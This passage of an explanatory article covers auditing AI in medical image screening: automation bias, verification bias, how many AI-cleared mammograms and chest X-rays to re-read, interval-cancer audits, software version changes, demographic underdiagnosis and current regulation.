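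The AI improved the readers' discrimination but led them to miss more faint cancers. With it, they found 16 cancers that they had missed before and missed 39 that they had found before. The most experienced reader changed 102 assessments from positive to negative and only 4 the other way. This reader reversed almost half of the positive assessments at the lowest level of suspicion, 10% at the next level and none at the highest.

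Radiologists do not always agree with AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI as when it was a human. Second readers may distrust a program more than a colleague, at least when they know that it has a high false-alarm rate. One precaution is to have radiologists record an assessment before they see the AI's answer, as in the liver trial. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends the same for breast imaging. This loses some of the time that AI could save, but it gives the hospital a running record of the cases in which the AI changed a radiologist's mind.

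### Finding misses among people called normal

Because a programme investigates only the people it flags, its misses look like correct results. Statisticians call this verification bias. In a population of 100,000, the invented model from the first section flags 10,700 people, of whom 800 are ill, and clears 89,300, of whom 200 are ill. If the programme counts only confirmed cases, it finds 800 cases and no misses, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 80%.

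When AI triages or assists, radiologists still see every image and can disagree with it. When it clears people on its own, the programme loses this source of information about its errors. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI cleared. They doubt that waiting for doctors to report errors would help much, because doctors rarely report problems with medical devices.

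#### How many cleared cases to re-read

A random sample allows a simple estimate:

misses among all cleared people = misses found / (share re-read × *r*)

where *r* is the re-reader's own sensitivity for these cases. If radiologists re-read 10% of the 89,300 cleared people and catch 70% of the missed cases, they should find about 14. Dividing by 0.10 × 0.7 gives back the 200.

The sample has to be large enough to contain some misses. If a share *m* of cleared people are ill, the number of re-readings that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them is

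*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *m* × *r*)

or roughly 3 / (*m* × *r*). The same number applies in reverse. If perfect re-readers find nothing in 3,000 cases, the true miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

A programme needs a larger sample to notice that a known miss rate has doubled, one that would contain about nine detectable misses at the old rate. It could then raise the alarm at 15 detectable misses. This would happen about 79% of the time if the rate had doubled, and about 4% of the time by chance if it had not changed.

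| Miss rate among cleared people | To find one miss, perfect re-reader | To find one miss, re-reader catches 70% | To notice a doubling, re-reader catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 | 1,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 | 12,900 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 21,400 | 64,000 |

Re-reading cleared images to check for misses is manageable for chest X-rays in a hospital where a fifth are abnormal, because a few hundred re-readings a month would soon reveal a problem. It is hard in breast screening. If a programme cleared scores 1 to 7, about 1 in 5,400 cleared women would have a cancer that double reading would have found. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take nearly 50,000 re-readings even by perfect readers, or a third of the readings the programme had saved.

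A programme can find misses faster by re-reading more of the images that scored just below the threshold. In the Norwegian data, scores 6 and 7 account for 20% of the healthy women with scores of 1 to 7 but 42% of the screen-detected cancers, so re-reading those images finds misses about twice as fast as sampling at random from scores 1 to 7. The programme then has to weight each score group by its share of all cleared women when it calculates the overall miss rate. It should still re-read some images with the lowest scores, because the model can give a very low score to an image that shows cancer.

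The re-readers should not know the AI's score or that the program has cleared every image in front of them. Otherwise they will expect to see no cancers and will find few of those present. Mixing in known cancers is a good way to prevent this, and it also measures *r*, but it may not make the re-readers any better at finding cancers. The title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* gives the result of one such test, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls searchers' tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn.

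#### Cancer registries and interval cancers

Re-reading scans can reveal only the cancers a radiologist can see. A programme can find other misses by linking its records to a cancer registry and looking for women diagnosed after a normal result. MASAI did this, but Gommers and colleagues did not publish the interval cancer results until January 2026, about three years after the last woman entered the trial in December 2022.

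Small programmes also have too few interval cancers to detect a rise quickly. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 20,000 women would have about 35, but chance alone could produce anywhere from about 24 to 47. A rise of a third could go unnoticed for years, so neighbouring programmes that use the same software would do well to pool their figures. They should also store the score, software version and threshold for each examination, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether the AI or the radiologist missed the cancer.

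The next step is to look at the old mammograms again, since many interval cancers were not visible at the time of screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) describe such an audit in Switzerland in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of 119 cases (31%), and only these count as potentially missed.

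An audit also has to check where the AI placed its marks. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that 8 had been plainly missed and another 10 had shown small but significant signs. The AI marked the correct spot in 16 of the 46 cases and a wrong one in 11, so counting every marked examination as a detection would have given 27 detections instead of 16. The reviewers knew that these women had later had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see, so an audit that mixes in healthy women gives a fairer count.

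#### Earlier warning signs

Other figures are available within days, such as the share of examinations that score above the threshold. If that share suddenly falls from 7% to 5%, the cause may be a new camera, a different group of patients or a software update. The fall does not prove that the model is missing more disease, but it is a good reason to re-read a sample at once. The programme should also count the images that the AI could not process, because a system that treats a missing score as a low one would clear those patients. In MASAI, 0.7% got no score, and these women had ordinary double reading.

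An update can improve a model's results for some cancers but not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A buyer who saw only the first result might think the update had also reduced the misses radiologists most need help with. Before switching to a new version, a programme should test it on a fixed set of its own past cases, including interval cancers.

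### Groups of patients with more misses

An acceptable average miss rate can hide a high rate in one group. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on large public collections of American chest X-rays and counted how often the classifiers labelled ill patients "no finding". The error was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

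The same groups tended to have fewer false alarms. This suggests that the model had a higher threshold for reporting disease in these groups, rather than simply being worse at distinguishing disease from normal. This could happen if disease was rarer in these groups in the training data.

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that the data alone could produce such differences. The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. If that software made more mistakes for one group, the measured miss rates would differ even for a fair classifier. Differences between groups in age and in how common each disease is can have a similar effect. This is a sound objection to the size of the gap, but it gives a hospital no reason to assume that its own model has none.

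Later studies found that the problem persists. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed much of the gap on data like the training data, but the corrected models often lost this advantage at other hospitals. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on X-rays and their reports. It missed disease more often in marginalised groups, particularly Black women, and the gaps were larger than those of radiologists.

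In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. The trial could not examine ethnicity, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record it. A programme needs a separate sample for each group it wants to check. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, each sample needs at least 300 re-readings to find a single miss, and many more to compare two groups. Lowering the threshold for one group may reduce its misses, but it is better to find out first whether bad labels, poorer images or too few training cases caused the gap.

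### What regulators and screening bodies require

British law does not currently allow AI to report X-rays alone. Nash and colleagues explain that the rules on medical radiation, known as IR(ME)R, require a human to sign off the report. An AI product also needs approval as a medical device. Data-protection law lets patients refuse decisions that a computer makes alone if they have serious effects, so a hospital would need a second route for patients who opt out. Many might. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed AI that works without a human.

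A European CE mark, such as the one held by Oxipit's program, allows a device to be sold for a stated purpose, but it does not override national rules on who may report an X-ray. European guidelines still recommend that two readers examine each mammogram. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires people who oversee high-risk AI to be aware of automation bias, though this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

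The United States has allowed AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor since it authorized IDx-DR in 2018. For mammograms, federal quality rules require clinics to follow up every positive result. Clinics have to review a woman's earlier mammograms only if they learn that she later developed breast cancer, so a clinic can comply without searching for women whose cancer it missed.

Professional bodies ask for more than the law requires, but they cannot enforce it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that in experiments even the most experienced readers have followed wrong AI suggestions. Nash and colleagues want makers to disclose how they defined "normal", and any program that works alone to meet at least the standards set for human reporters. They also call for agreement on who is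 liable for such a program's errors, since makers' instructions usually hold the health professional using the device responsible, and no professional would be using a program that works alone.
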